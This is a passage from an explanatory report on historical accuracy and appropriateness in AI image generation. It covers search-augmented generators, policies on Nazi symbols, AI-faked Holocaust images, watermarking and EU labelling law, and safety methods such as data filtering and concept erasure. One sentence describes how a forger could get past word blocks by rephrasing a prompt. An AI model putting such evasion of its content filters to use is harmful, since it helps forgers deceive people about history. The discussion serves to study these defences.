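$Q$ is picture quality, $\epsilon$ is a small threshold, and the average covers all the prompts that need that fact. The answer changes as the generator improves, so the generator first learns from researched prompts, and the search model then learns from the searches that improved that generator's pictures.

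This second stage helped the small generator FLUX.2 Klein 4B on both kinds of prompt. The complete system scored 31.8 on prompts that needed knowledge and 56.9 on those that did not, compared with 25.0 and 49.9 for the trained generator without search. However, according to the paper's appendix, this generator did worse with search than without it on prompts that mainly needed facts from text, possibly because it could not draw what the facts described.

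### Search in commercial image generators

Google introduced Nano Banana Pro in November 2025. Feng and colleagues describe it as able to search for text but not for reference pictures, and their results fit that description. Adding Gen-Searcher improved the visual details in Nano Banana Pro's pictures but hardly changed the accuracy of the writing in them.

Google's *Nano Banana 2* claims that the model draws on information and images from the web. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash image*, the developer page for the same model, lists image search as a new feature. Google's *Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model* promises "more detailed depictions inspired by real-life references". However, detail does not guarantee accuracy, and portraits of Nightingale include lamps that are carefully painted but inaccurate.

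OpenAI makes a similar claim for the thinking mode in ChatGPT Images 2.0, but its system card reports no measurements of the results' historical accuracy.

The closest independent measurement comes from Wang and colleagues' test. The first two columns give each product's average score out of 100.

| Product | Prompts that need no outside knowledge | Prompts that need it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
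| OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 | 71.1 | 71.0 | −0.1 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 75.0 | 65.3 | −9.7 |
| The original Nano Banana | 63.1 | 44.1 | −19.0 |
| Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2 | 70.7 | 31.6 | −39.1 |

The paper's main text attributes the small drops for GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro to built-in search, but its appendix notes that public documentation does not specify whether the tested versions used search. These generators may instead have learned more in training or follow detailed prompts better. Running the same product with search on and off would show whether search explains the small drops.

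The results also do not separate historical prompts from other prompts. The overall score averages up to nine measures, including image quality and composition, so a well-made picture with the wrong armour can still score well.

The grading has a similar weakness to KnowGen's. A language model chose the facts to test, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash graded the pictures. Its scores correlated well with human ratings on 500 pictures (0.87), but less well when the picture depended on written details. If these models reproduced the popular belief about Nightingale's lamp, a picture with the correct lantern could lose points.

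Searching also adds to the price. According to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*, developers using Nano Banana 2 get 5,000 free image searches a month and pay $14 for each further 1,000. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels costs 6.7 cents, so one paid search adds about a fifth to its price and three add more than 60%.

Google's newest model, Nano Banana 3, may make it easier to correct a picture after it is generated. Alessio and Segaran (2026) say in *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images* that it can make precise edits and keep characters consistent over several rounds. If that holds for historical scenes, a user who finds the museum's description could replace Nightingale's lamp without changing her face.

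### Missing records, copied styles and blended people

Retrieval works best for errors that a source can correct, such as the shape of a known object, the face of a named person or the make-up of a documented group. It is less useful for an anonymous doctor in 1850 or a crowd in Roman London, because there is no record of what they looked like. After each round, ORIG can either search again or start writing the prompt. It cannot report that the evidence is missing, so the user gets a picture either way. If the search finds a modern artist's reconstruction of Roman London, the picture may look well researched but repeat that artist's guesses.

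Reference pictures can also make a generator more likely to depict a period in the style of that period's media, because it may copy the style of an old print or photograph along with its content. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by stating in the prompt which features to borrow from each reference, but the generator still receives the picture and may copy other features too.

Scenes with several people are harder still. Wang and colleagues report that visual search can introduce faults such as blended identities. Feng and colleagues found that Qwen-Image could fail to draw several characters correctly even when the search had found the right information. A picture of Nightingale with a known army doctor might therefore mix their features, even if the model had a good photograph of each.

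## When an image is inappropriate to its context

An image is contextually inappropriate if it doesn't suit the request, the audience, the subject or the use, so the same image can be appropriate in one place and inappropriate in another. For example, whether a picture of Florence Nightingale's ward should show amputations depends on who asked for it and who will see it. A museum can't settle that, as it could settle which lamp she carried.

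Being inappropriate to its context is different from being inaccurate, which means conflicting with the evidence. It is also different from being offensive, because people can take offence at a picture that serves its purpose well, such as a photograph of a lynching in a history museum. Whether an image is illegal depends on the country and sometimes on how the image is used. Germany, for example, bans the public display of Nazi symbols but exempts teaching, research and art.

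| Case | Example | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and suitable | A Berlin street in August 1936, hung with swastika flags, for a secondary-school lesson on the Olympic Games | Nothing needs fixing |
| Accurate but unsuitable | Bodies at a newly liberated concentration camp, for a class of six-year-olds | A different picture, or an older audience |
| Inaccurate but suitable | A Neanderthal checking a smartphone, on a birthday card | Nothing, as long as the joke is plain |
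| Inaccurate and unsuitable | Well-fed, well-dressed prisoners in a picture captioned as the liberation of Auschwitz | Withdrawing it, since thinner prisoners would still leave a fake photograph |

The Auschwitz picture is a real example, described in *Fears history is being rewritten with AI technology* by the Australian news agency AAP. It also shows the danger of sanitizing an atrocity to make it suitable for children. If a system gives six-year-olds a picture of the camp with healthy prisoners and a tidy yard, the picture is false and still isn't right for them. Suggesting another subject, such as a child's suitcase, does less harm.

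### Swastikas, satire and unrequested sexual content

Swastika flags lined Berlin's main streets during the 1936 Olympics, so a picture of those streets for a history lesson would be wrong without them. The same flag on a poster celebrating Hitler's birthday is a tribute. Software that only recognises the symbol will treat the two pictures alike. They differ in composition, caption and purpose, but the system may have little evidence of the purpose, since anyone can claim to be a teacher.

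A request for a Nazi-style poster for a lesson on propaganda is harder to judge, because the picture would be celebratory but the purpose is sound. Many genuine posters survive, and the class would learn more from them than from an imitation, so the best response may be to direct the teacher to an archive.

Whether religious satire is appropriate depends more on its audience than on its historical accuracy. Many Muslims object to any picture of Muhammad, however respectful, although Persian and Ottoman painters depicted him in manuscripts. A lesson that shows those paintings could offend some pupils and still be appropriate. A cartoon mocking him might suit a satirical magazine whose readers expect it, but not a worksheet on world religions.

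If a user asks for "a nurse in 1916" and gets a woman in a short, tight costume, the system is entirely at fault. The costume is an anachronism, but lengthening the skirt might not be enough, because a pose or camera angle can sexualise a woman in a correct uniform. Nudity isn't a reliable test of whether an image is inappropriate either. Greek athletes competed naked, so a nude runner from 480 BCE can be accurate and not sexual, though a publisher of children's worksheets would probably want the nudity hidden.

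### Developers' rules for historical subjects

Developers' published rules mostly list kinds of content, and few mention history. In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5, the category that includes religious figures also covers religious satire and fabricated or compromising depictions of real people. OpenAI doesn't ban these subjects outright, since about three-quarters of the hostile test prompts in that category produced a picture that OpenAI counted as safe.

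When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generation in March 2025, it allowed hateful symbols such as swastikas in educational or neutral settings, provided the picture did not clearly praise an extremist agenda. The system card for Images 2.5 neither repeats nor withdraws that rule.

Google's general policy on generative AI, as revised in December 2024, allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. But Gemini's 2024 rule against photorealistic pictures of identifiable people would have barred a realistic picture of Hitler at the Olympic stadium, even for a teacher with a good educational reason. Adobe took a broader position, stating that Firefly was not meant for photorealistic historical scenes.

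| Subject | OpenAI | Google | Adobe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swastika in a lesson | Allowed in 2025 if the picture did not praise extremism | Possible under the educational exception | No specific rule in its 2024 statement |
| Realistic picture of a real person | Restricts fabricated or compromising depictions | Ruled out for Gemini in 2024 | Outside Firefly's stated purpose |
| Realistic picture of a real event | Treats convincing deepfakes as violations | No specific rule in its 2024 statement on Gemini | Outside Firefly's stated purpose |

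None of these rules determines how graphic a picture of the Battle of the Somme may be. A ban on gore protects children from seeing it unexpectedly, but it can also make a battlefield look misleadingly peaceful.

Blocking words is a cruder approach. Victoria Grace Richardson-Walden, who directs a research group on Holocaust memory, told AAP that many models block terms such as "Hitler" or "Holocaust". She worries that if people come to rely on AI for information, heavy censorship of this one event could make it invisible. Word blocks also seem likely to stop teachers more often than forgers, because a forger can avoid both words by asking for an old black-and-white photograph of thin people in striped clothes behind barbed wire.

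### Invented pictures that pass for historical records

A generated image can show the right uniforms, huts and weather and still mislead, because it looks like a photograph taken at the scene. It is false evidence even if something very like it happened, and this is a separate wrong from inaccuracy.

In *Anne Frank statue graffiti image is an AI-generated fake*, Summers describes an example from November 2026. A picture on social media appeared to show a masked activist spraying "Free Palestine" on a statue of Anne Frank in Amsterdam. Pro-Palestine activists really had vandalised such a statue several times, but this picture was AI-generated, and exposing it as fake could lead people to doubt the real attacks.

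Other pictures appear to document events that never happened. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes an online community that makes "synthetic history", including pictures of an invented 2001 earthquake and tsunami in Cascadia, a region of western North America. These pictures are harmless as art shared among people who know the events are invented. The report warns that an autocratic government could use the same method to rewrite its own history and prepare its population for war.

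Image generators make such forgeries easier because they can apply a period's visual style even when the prompt doesn't request it. For example, a prompt for a scene set in the 1940s can produce an image that looks like an archive photograph.

### Fabricated Holocaust images

The best-documented cases concern Nazi concentration camps. In May 2025, journalists at the Israeli site Newsru.co.il noticed Facebook pages posting short biographies of Holocaust victims with AI-generated portraits. Provereno's *Holocaust for Sale* (2025) reports that most of the captions were also fabricated, and attributes the posts to scammers exploiting Facebook's payments to creators. By the end of the year, some sites carried a new example every minute, according to historian Iris Groschek in CBS News' *concern over "AI slop" rewriting history* (2026).

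Sometimes a fake image replaced a real photograph. The Auschwitz Memorial had published a verified picture of Helena Waterman-de Jong, a victim of the Nazis. Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media* reports that the Facebook page "90's History" posted an AI-generated portrait instead. The page also reworded biographical facts from the memorial's posts, which made the fake portrait more credible.

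Some survivors have found such posts about themselves. *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait* reports that Peter Kraus, a retired doctor in Queensland, said a supposed photograph of him aged eight was not of him. It lacked the glasses he wore at that age. Kraus called the post's story "made up, but not totally". It said he had been deported to Auschwitz, but in fact the train carrying his family there was diverted after a bombing destroyed or damaged a bridge.

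On 13 January 2026, German memorials and research institutions published an open letter to social media platforms about AI-generated images that distort the Holocaust. Arolsen Archives' *Consistent action against AI-generated Holocaust distortions on social media platforms* gives their two explanations for the images: content farms post them to earn advertising revenue, and other accounts post them to blur the facts or swap the roles of victim and perpetrator. The institutions also fear that people who see many fakes will start to doubt authentic documents.

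They asked platforms to do five things:

1. Work with memorials and archives to improve detection.
2. Act against content that distorts history before users report it.
3. Let users report such content as misinformation.
4. Stop paying the accounts that spread it.
5. Label all AI-generated content, and remove it if its creator breaks the labelling rule.

The institutions think AI can be useful in history teaching and did not ask for a ban on its use there. Germany's government joined the call for action, according to CTV News' *Alarm in Germany over AI Holocaust imagery*.

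Possin's *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte* ("AI slop writes history") gives the first figures on what these posts contain. For the memorials in Hamburg, he collected 50 pictures and 50 videos that 60 Facebook accounts had posted between June and early August 2026. Of these posts, 33% showed prisoners supporting one another, 28% showed grateful prisoners with their liberators, 18% focused on the perpetrators, and only 11% showed dead or badly injured prisoners. Possin concludes that the posts romanticise the Holocaust more than they play it down, whereas the open letter's complaint was that they trivialise it.

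He suggests that the lack of bodies may reflect respect for the dead or the platforms' strict rules on violence. If the rules are the reason, a measure meant to prevent inappropriate images has made the false record less violent than the real events.

Sixty-eight of the 100 posts were in black and white or sepia, which fits images that pass as historical records. None of the 100 went viral, and the median post had 115 likes. Possin considers the number of such posts the problem. He started from searches for the Neuengamme camp, followed Facebook's suggestions and limited how many posts he included from very active accounts, so his percentages don't describe Facebook as a whole.

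Facebook had labelled 52% of the pictures but only 16% of the videos as AI-generated. Of all the posts, 56% had no such label from either Facebook or the accounts. Users pointed out the use of AI under one post in five.

### Generated scenes in history documentaries

Broadcasters also use generated scenes, with less deceptive aims. *Wenn die historische Wahrheit egal ist* ("When historical truth doesn't matter"; Warkus, 2026) criticises an episode of *Terra X History*, a series by the German public broadcaster ZDF. The episode shows men in capes and three-cornered hats plotting rebellion in a smoky Boston tavern in 1773. Warkus argues that such scenes reveal more about the imagery of popular culture than about the events.

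Documentaries have long used actors for the same purpose, and a reader commenting on the article saw no difference between a low-budget staged scene and a low-budget generated one. The comparison is fair for the tavern, because nobody could have filmed Boston in 1773 and viewers will take either version as an illustration. The two still differ in control. A costume designer can explain why a character wears a particular hat, and DW points out that a production team decides how to portray the past, while a generator draws on large datasets without understanding the context.

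Warkus also mentions generated video of Silke Maier-Witt, a former member of the West German terrorist group Red Army Faction. The comparison with actors is weaker here because television cameras were common in the 1970s, and a viewer could easily mistake a generated shot of a real person for archive footage. According to DW, generated scenes are most dangerous for periods from which real footage exists. A broadcaster can reduce the danger with a caption that stays on screen for the whole scene, since someone who sees only a clip won't see a notice in the closing credits.

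### Effects on belief and memory

People are poor at spotting generated pictures. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 users tried to tell real photographs from Midjourney pictures and were right 54% of the time. The pictures were deliberately difficult and not historical, but a grainy "archive" look is unlikely to make the task easier.

*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such pictures alter memory. In the study, 200 people viewed 24 photographs, played Pac-Man for two minutes, then viewed a second set. Depending on the group, the second set contained the same photographs, AI-edited versions, or videos made from either. Half of the pictures in the edited sets had changes, such as added soldiers. Everyone then answered questions about the originals.

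On the 12 pictures that could differ, people gave an average of 2.3 false answers after seeing the unedited photographs again, 3.8 after seeing edited pictures, and 4.6 after seeing videos of edited pictures. Documentary and archive pictures followed the same trend, though only four of the 12 were of this kind.

The experiment measures how a second picture interferes with the memory of a first one seen minutes earlier. Someone looking at a fake image of 1945 usually has no original to misremember. In an older experiment closer to that situation, Frenda and colleagues (2013) showed people doctored photographs of political events that had never happened, and nearly half said they remembered the events.

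Realistic video is not always more persuasive than words. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) found that homemade deepfakes caused false memories of invented political scandals, but not consistently more than plain text did. In *Deepfaking the Past*, Soto-Sanfiel and Fu found that people who watched deepfakes of historical figures remembered less, believed less and forgot sooner than people who read text. They attribute this to their audience being analytically engaged, which may not be true of people scrolling through Facebook.

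Repetition could matter more than realism in making people believe an image. Tel Aviv University's *TAU study highlights risks of using AI in visual media* reports that people were more likely to believe a picture showed something real if they had seen it before, even if AI had made it. This only loosely fits Possin's concern about volume, because the study repeated the same images, while Facebook users mostly see new variations on a few themes.

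### How C2PA and SynthID work

Viewers can't reliably recognise a generated picture, so its provenance data is important. OpenAI uses two kinds, C2PA metadata and the SynthID watermark, which fail in different ways.

C2PA works like a signed certificate inside the image file:

1. The generator writes a statement of which tool made the picture and that the tool used AI.
2. It computes a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the picture.
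3. It signs the statement and the hash with a secret cryptographic key.
4. A viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If either fails to match, someone has changed the picture or the statement.

The signature makes the statement hard to forge, but the statement can still easily be lost. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and many websites discard metadata when they compress an upload. The copy then looks like any other picture with no recorded history.

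SynthID watermarks an image by changing its pixels, too faintly to see, in a pattern that a trained detector can recognize. Google DeepMind designed the watermark to survive cropping, filters and ordinary compression, so it can survive a screenshot that destroys the metadata. Heavy editing or a deliberate attack can still weaken it. OpenAI presents the watermark and metadata as complementary and acknowledges that there is "no single solution to provenance", but its system card gives no figures for how often either survives.

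In AAP's fact-checks, Gemini identified the supposed photograph of another survivor, Regina Zielinski, as AI-generated, and Summers reports that Meta's verification tool did the same for the picture of Kraus. If the tools relied on hidden marks, as Gemini's check for SynthID does, the marks had survived posting on Facebook. That would be slight evidence that the obstacle to labelling such pictures is the platform's practice more than the technology.

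A missing AI mark proves very little, because many generators don't add one. A mark also doesn't distinguish an invented image from a genuine photograph that someone coloured with an AI tool. Archives can sign their own scans, but a signature shows only that the archive vouches for the scan today, not that a photographer took the picture in 1945.

### Labels and what viewers believe

In *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs*, Nash tested a plain disclaimer on 203 British adults. One group saw a genuine photograph of the 2012 Olympic torch relay, another saw a version with added protesters and riot police, and a third saw that version with a prominent note that it had been "Photoshopped".

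The doctored photograph changed the answers to three of nine questions, including the share of spectators who were protesters. The note made no detectable difference to those three. In a small pilot, 27 of 32 people could repeat the note's message, so most participants had probably read it. Two more experiments used a crudely doctored photograph of the 2011 royal wedding, in which a police motorcycle had no front wheel, and found similar effects. All the effects were small. Nash attributes them to a picture making an event easier to imagine and more familiar, even for someone who knows the picture is fake.

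*The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) also reports that deepfakes influenced people who believed the warning and knew the video was fake. Pataranutaporn and colleagues' participants formed false memories even though the edited pictures appeared under the heading "AI-enhanced image". The heading may have given so little protection because it did not reveal what had changed. In the study of homemade deepfakes, by contrast, participants showed no lasting measurable change in beliefs or memories after a debriefing.

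Patchy labelling may also mislead viewers into trusting unlabelled fakes. Suppose a feed contains 100 genuine historical photographs and 100 fakes, and the platform labels 34 of the fakes, the overall rate in Possin's collection. Of the 166 unlabelled pictures, 66 are fake, so the absence of a label lowers the chance that a picture is fake only from 50% to about 40%.

### The EU's labelling duties

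EU law now requires some labelling. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), the transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but a recent amendment delayed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027.

Article 50 of the AI Act imposes two duties that matter for historical pictures. Companies that provide generators must mark the output in a machine-readable way, as FEDIL's *AI Act update* explains. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Usercentrics. Those who use a system professionally to publish a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The Act's definition of a deepfake covers pictures that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

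A fabricated photograph of Auschwitz fits the EU AI Act's definition of a deepfake well, but an image of a tavern in 1773 fits it poorly because few viewers would think it authentic. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, the Act requires only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work. A broadcaster can't avoid the disclosure duty by having an editor review the picture, because the Act's exemption for editorial review applies only to text.

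Article 50 does not require a platform to label a picture that someone else posted, so it falls short of what the memorials asked for. Enforcement will also be difficult because most of the accounts behind the Australian fakes operate from Pakistan, according to Meta's data.

### What a label can correct

A fake archive photograph implies that someone was there with a camera. The label "AI-generated" contradicts that but does not address the content. Viewers would learn from a label on the portrait of Peter Kraus that nobody took that photograph, but not that he wore glasses or that he never reached Auschwitz.

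An image generator might show British soldiers on the Somme in 1916 in battledress, a uniform the army adopted in the late 1930s. A viewer who reads a label identifying the picture as AI-generated will know that it is not a photograph, but can still get the wrong idea of what the soldiers wore. Correcting that takes a new picture or a caption that identifies the error.

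## Removing or steering away from content inside the generator

Developers can change what the generator tends to draw as well as label its pictures. Labels alone leave errors in place, such as the wrong uniform in a picture of the Somme. To change the output itself, developers can remove images from the training data, adjust the calculation while the model generates a picture, or retrain the finished model to suppress particular content. Researchers developed these methods mainly to prevent nudity, violence and copied artistic styles, so most of the evidence about their effect on pictures of the past is indirect.

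### Filtering the training images

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company filtered the training data for its 2022 generator. OpenAI trained classifiers to recognise graphic violence and sexual content, ran them over hundreds of millions of captioned images and removed what they flagged. The filters removed about 5% of the images, and most of the removed images broke no rule. OpenAI accepted these false positives because teaching a model something later is easier than removing something it has already learned.

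To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained one copy of an earlier generator on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. The filtered copy produced less explicit content, but its pictures of "a ceo" showed almost only men, while the unfiltered copy's included some women. The filters had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and that of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggested that this was because the training images showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might be biased too.

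OpenAI's first repair was to make some of the remaining images count for more in training:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{filtered} \mid \text{image})}$$

A separate classifier estimated how likely each image was to come from the unfiltered or the filtered collection. An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection counted four times. This shrank the change in both words to about 1%. But weighting cannot restore a subject that the filter removed completely.

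For DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad training-data filters for sexual and violent images and relied on narrower filters for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

Filtering unsafe images out of the training data reduces unsafe outputs but does not eliminate them. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator on collections with different shares of unsafe images and tested each version on 10,000 prompts, nine-tenths of them hostile. When 9.6% of the training images were unsafe, 26.4% of the outputs were unsafe. With no unsafe training images, the figure was still 16.6%. On harmless prompts, it was about 1% in every version.

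They found no measurable loss of quality, but they measured it on everyday captions, and their main training images were AI-generated, so the result provides little evidence about historical scenes. Their finding about weapons is more useful for history. Images of weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in their original collection, but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4.1 percentage points by which those unsafe images raised the rate of unsafe outputs. If the same holds for other collections, developers could keep many pictures of weapons with little loss of safety.

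### War photographs and classical nudes

*How OpenAI Reduces risks for DALL·E 2* reproduces an OpenAI caption reporting that the filtered model almost never produced guns for the prompt "military protest". This single prompt is the closest thing to a direct test on war imagery. By inference, a filter for graphic violence could also distort pictures of the Somme, because it would remove photographs of the dead and wounded first and leave the generator to learn about the war from parades, portraits and posed groups.

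The evidence about classical art comes from classifiers, not generators. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested three publicly available classifiers on 3,173 nudes from WikiArt. The classifiers marked 7.4%, 8.0% and 35.8% of them as unsafe, with the highest rates for works from before the twentieth century. The strictest flagged about half of the female nudes from before 1800. The most lenient was no better at recognising art, since it also missed more than a quarter of a set of pornographic pictures.

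Combining classifiers makes the losses larger. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana et al., 2026) describes an open collection of 104 million images that excludes any picture flagged by at least one detector. Under that rule, the three classifiers in the art study would have discarded 39% of the nudes, although fewer than 3% were flagged by all three. This shows how quickly false alarms add up, though the 39% figure does not apply to MONET, which used a partly different set of detectors. A generator trained on the remaining images would probably learn less about Greek sculpture and Renaissance painting.

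DALL-E 2's filters may have contributed to its failure with Laocoön, since the sculpture shows three naked figures in agony. Offert's explanation does not depend on this guess.

Quality filters could remove more historical images than safety filters do. Before any safety check, Aubin and colleagues discarded pictures from their two largest sources that were smaller than 512 by 512 pixels or had a low score for visual appeal. This left about 91 million of more than 2.8 billion pictures, and the safety filters then removed about 2.5 million of those. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) describes a similar score for visual appeal and a test that discards pictures whose compressed files are unusually small for their dimensions. A faded, low-resolution scan of a street in 1890 could fail such tests even if it contained nothing objectionable, though neither paper reports how many old photographs its filters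 removed.

### Steering with the prompt's own arithmetic

In classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced, a diffusion model makes each of its noise predictions twice, once with the prompt and once without. One network can do both because the training program hides the caption from it some of the time. The generator then combines the two predictions:

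$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\right]$$

- $z_t$ is the unfinished picture, as an array of numbers, at stage $t$.
- $c_p$ is the encoded prompt.
- $\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$ is the noise that the network, with its trained weights $\theta$, predicts without the prompt.
- $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p)$ is its prediction with the prompt.
- $s$ is the guidance scale, which sets how far the prompt moves the result.
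- $\tilde{\epsilon}$ is the combined prediction that the program uses.

Suppose the network predicts 0.20 for one number in the array without the prompt and 0.30 with it, and the scale is 7.5. The result is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95, so the program greatly exaggerates the difference the prompt makes.

*Generative Models* (2026) lists DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the models that adopted classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improves individual pictures but reduces variety across them. A high guidance scale may therefore strengthen a model's default depictions, such as showing a doctor in 1850 with a beard.

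The same arithmetic can push a picture away from something. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, added a third prediction, for a written description $c_S$ of unwanted content:

$$\bar{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t) - \gamma\right]$$

$$\gamma = \mu\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\right]$$

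Here $\bar{\epsilon}$ is the new combined prediction and $\gamma$ is the safety term. The factor $\mu$ has a separate value, from 0 to 1, for each number in the array. It is 0 where the prediction for the prompt exceeds the one for the unwanted content by at least a set threshold, so the safety term does not change those numbers.

If the prediction for the unwanted content is 0.32 and $\mu$ is 1, the safety term is 0.32 − 0.20 = 0.12. The result is 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.12) = 0.05, compared with 0.95 without the safety term. The program usually waits a few steps before applying the term, so that the picture's layout is already in place.

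Schramowski and colleagues tested steering on 4,703 prompts that were likely to produce inappropriate pictures. Their classifiers flagged 39% of Stable Diffusion's pictures without steering and 9% with the strongest steering. In a separate test of general prompts, about 63% of users judged the steered pictures at least as good as the unsteered ones.

Neither test covered history, and the description of unwanted content suits it poorly. The description includes violence, suffering, blood, weapons and nudity, which would work against an accurate picture of the Somme or of Nightingale's ward. The medium setting tended to replace nudity with something like a bikini, and stronger settings added more clothing, which could be anachronistic on a Greek runner of 480 BCE. However, the description is ordinary text, so a history publisher could delete "weapons" from it, and the weakest setting may leave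 nudity in an oil painting unchanged.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić tried a simpler version, the negative prompt, on SDXL. It replaces the prediction made without a prompt with the prediction for the unwanted content. Steering away from one style does not determine which style replaces it, so SDXL could produce paintings instead of black-and-white images.

Schramowski and colleagues advise against filtering all inappropriate images out of the training data, because a model cannot steer away from a concept it has never learned.

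### DALL-E 3's guided second attempt

OpenAI used a related method to reduce suggestive pictures that nobody had asked for. An early version of DALL-E 3 sometimes sexualised people in response to harmless prompts, such as one for a picnic in a park. The remedy had three steps:

1. An output filter flagged the finished picture as suggestive.
2. The system sent the prompt to DALL-E 3 again with a special marker.
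3. The marker made the generator use the classifier for suggestive content during generation, moving each step away from images likely to trigger it.

This method uses classifier guidance, an older technique in which a separate classifier determines the direction in which to steer the image. It doesn't require a written description of the unwanted content, but someone must first train the classifier. The method makes a second attempt only when a picture is flagged, so most pictures stay unchanged.

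The rate fell to 0.7% for the released version on a set of prompts designed to provoke unintended or borderline suggestive pictures. OpenAI did not give the starting rate or separate the effect of the retry from that of its other safeguards. A retry might give the 1916 nurse in a short, tight costume a longer skirt, but nothing in the method would make her uniform historically accurate.

In its card for Images 2.5, OpenAI describes filtering of the training data and checks before and after generation, but no steering during it.

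### Erasing a concept from the weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can delete the code that steers it. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, addressed this by training the push into the model itself. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion, starts with two copies of a generator. One stays fixed, and training changes the other until its predictions match this target:

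$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t)\right]$$

The fixed copy has weights $\theta^*$ and the changing copy has weights $\theta$. The concept's name is $c$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. If the fixed copy predicts 0.20 without the name and 0.32 with it, and $\eta$ is 1, the changing copy learns to predict 0.08. Training takes 1,000 small updates and requires only the name, not a collection of images.

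When a model is trained to remove a named concept, the effect depends on which weights the training changes. Changing only the weights that connect the picture to the prompt removes an artist's style mostly when the prompt mentions the artist. Changing the other weights removes content more widely, which suits nudity because it can appear even when users don't request it.

On the same 4,703 prompts, the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 made 796 pictures with exposed body parts, and the version with "nudity" erased made 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers trained from the start on filtered images, made 417.

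Erasing one kind of object can also make a model worse at generating others. When Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object one at a time, a classifier's average recognition rate fell from 78% to 13% for the erased object and from 78% to 63% for the other nine. Erasing the French horn harmed the others most, lowering their rate from 76% to 49%. Erasing "church" tended to remove the crosses but leave the buildings. A medieval town full of churches without crosses would be inaccurate, but many viewers would not notice.

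### Damage to related content

Later methods have changed the trade-off but not removed it. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) compared five of them on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each of 15 artists, the researchers erased the artist's style, then measured how often a classifier recognised that style and the styles of similar artists.

| Method | Erased artist recognised | Similar artists recognised |
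|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 72.3% | 69.0% |
| UCE | 21.1% | 61.0% |
| MACE | 20.2% | 49.2% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 15.1% | 40.3% |
| AdvUnlearn | 14.5% | 27.4% |
| Receler | 8.7% | 22.8% |

The more thoroughly a method erased one artist's style, the more it damaged the styles of others. After Hieronymus Bosch was erased, models struggled with the style of Albrecht Altdorfer, a German painter a generation younger. Erasing Edgar Degas changed pictures in the style of Mary Cassatt, his friend and fellow Impressionist. These pairs suggest that erasure is particularly risky for historical pictures, because the objects most similar to an erased one often come from the same period.

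*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) also found that erasing a concept mostly damaged closely related concepts. But the damage can spread further. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), erasing Van Gogh with some methods affected pictures of churches as well as pictures in the style of Picasso.

When erasing a concept, developers can give the model a list of related concepts to preserve. Amara and colleagues found that this reduced the damage from erasure but left distortions, and that the erased concept began to return as the list grew. Erased content can sometimes be recovered in other ways too.

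The choice of replacement also affects historical accuracy. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a method that maps the erased concept to a broader category. If a developer mapped "swastika flag" to "flag", a picture of Berlin in August 1936 might still show flags, but not ones that identify the Nazi regime.

Erasure has also been applied to models other than diffusion models. *Obliviate* (2026) uses a similar negative push in autoregressive generators and reports that a stronger push generally erases more but reduces image quality. Moderate strengths kept quality close to the original in Liquid, while larger ones caused a pronounced loss in EMU3-Gen.

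*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) scores the erased concept and the preserved ones separately, using objects such as cars in various colours and materials. A test for historical use would need different prompts, such as ones that check whether a model can still draw the much older swastikas of Hindu and Buddhist art after the Nazi flag has been erased.

### Training towards accurate pictures

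Developers can also retrain a model to favor the images they want. In preference training, judges compare images made from the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce images like the ones they prefer. If the judges chose images for historical accuracy, this method could favor the right lamp or capital without anyone listing every possible mistake.

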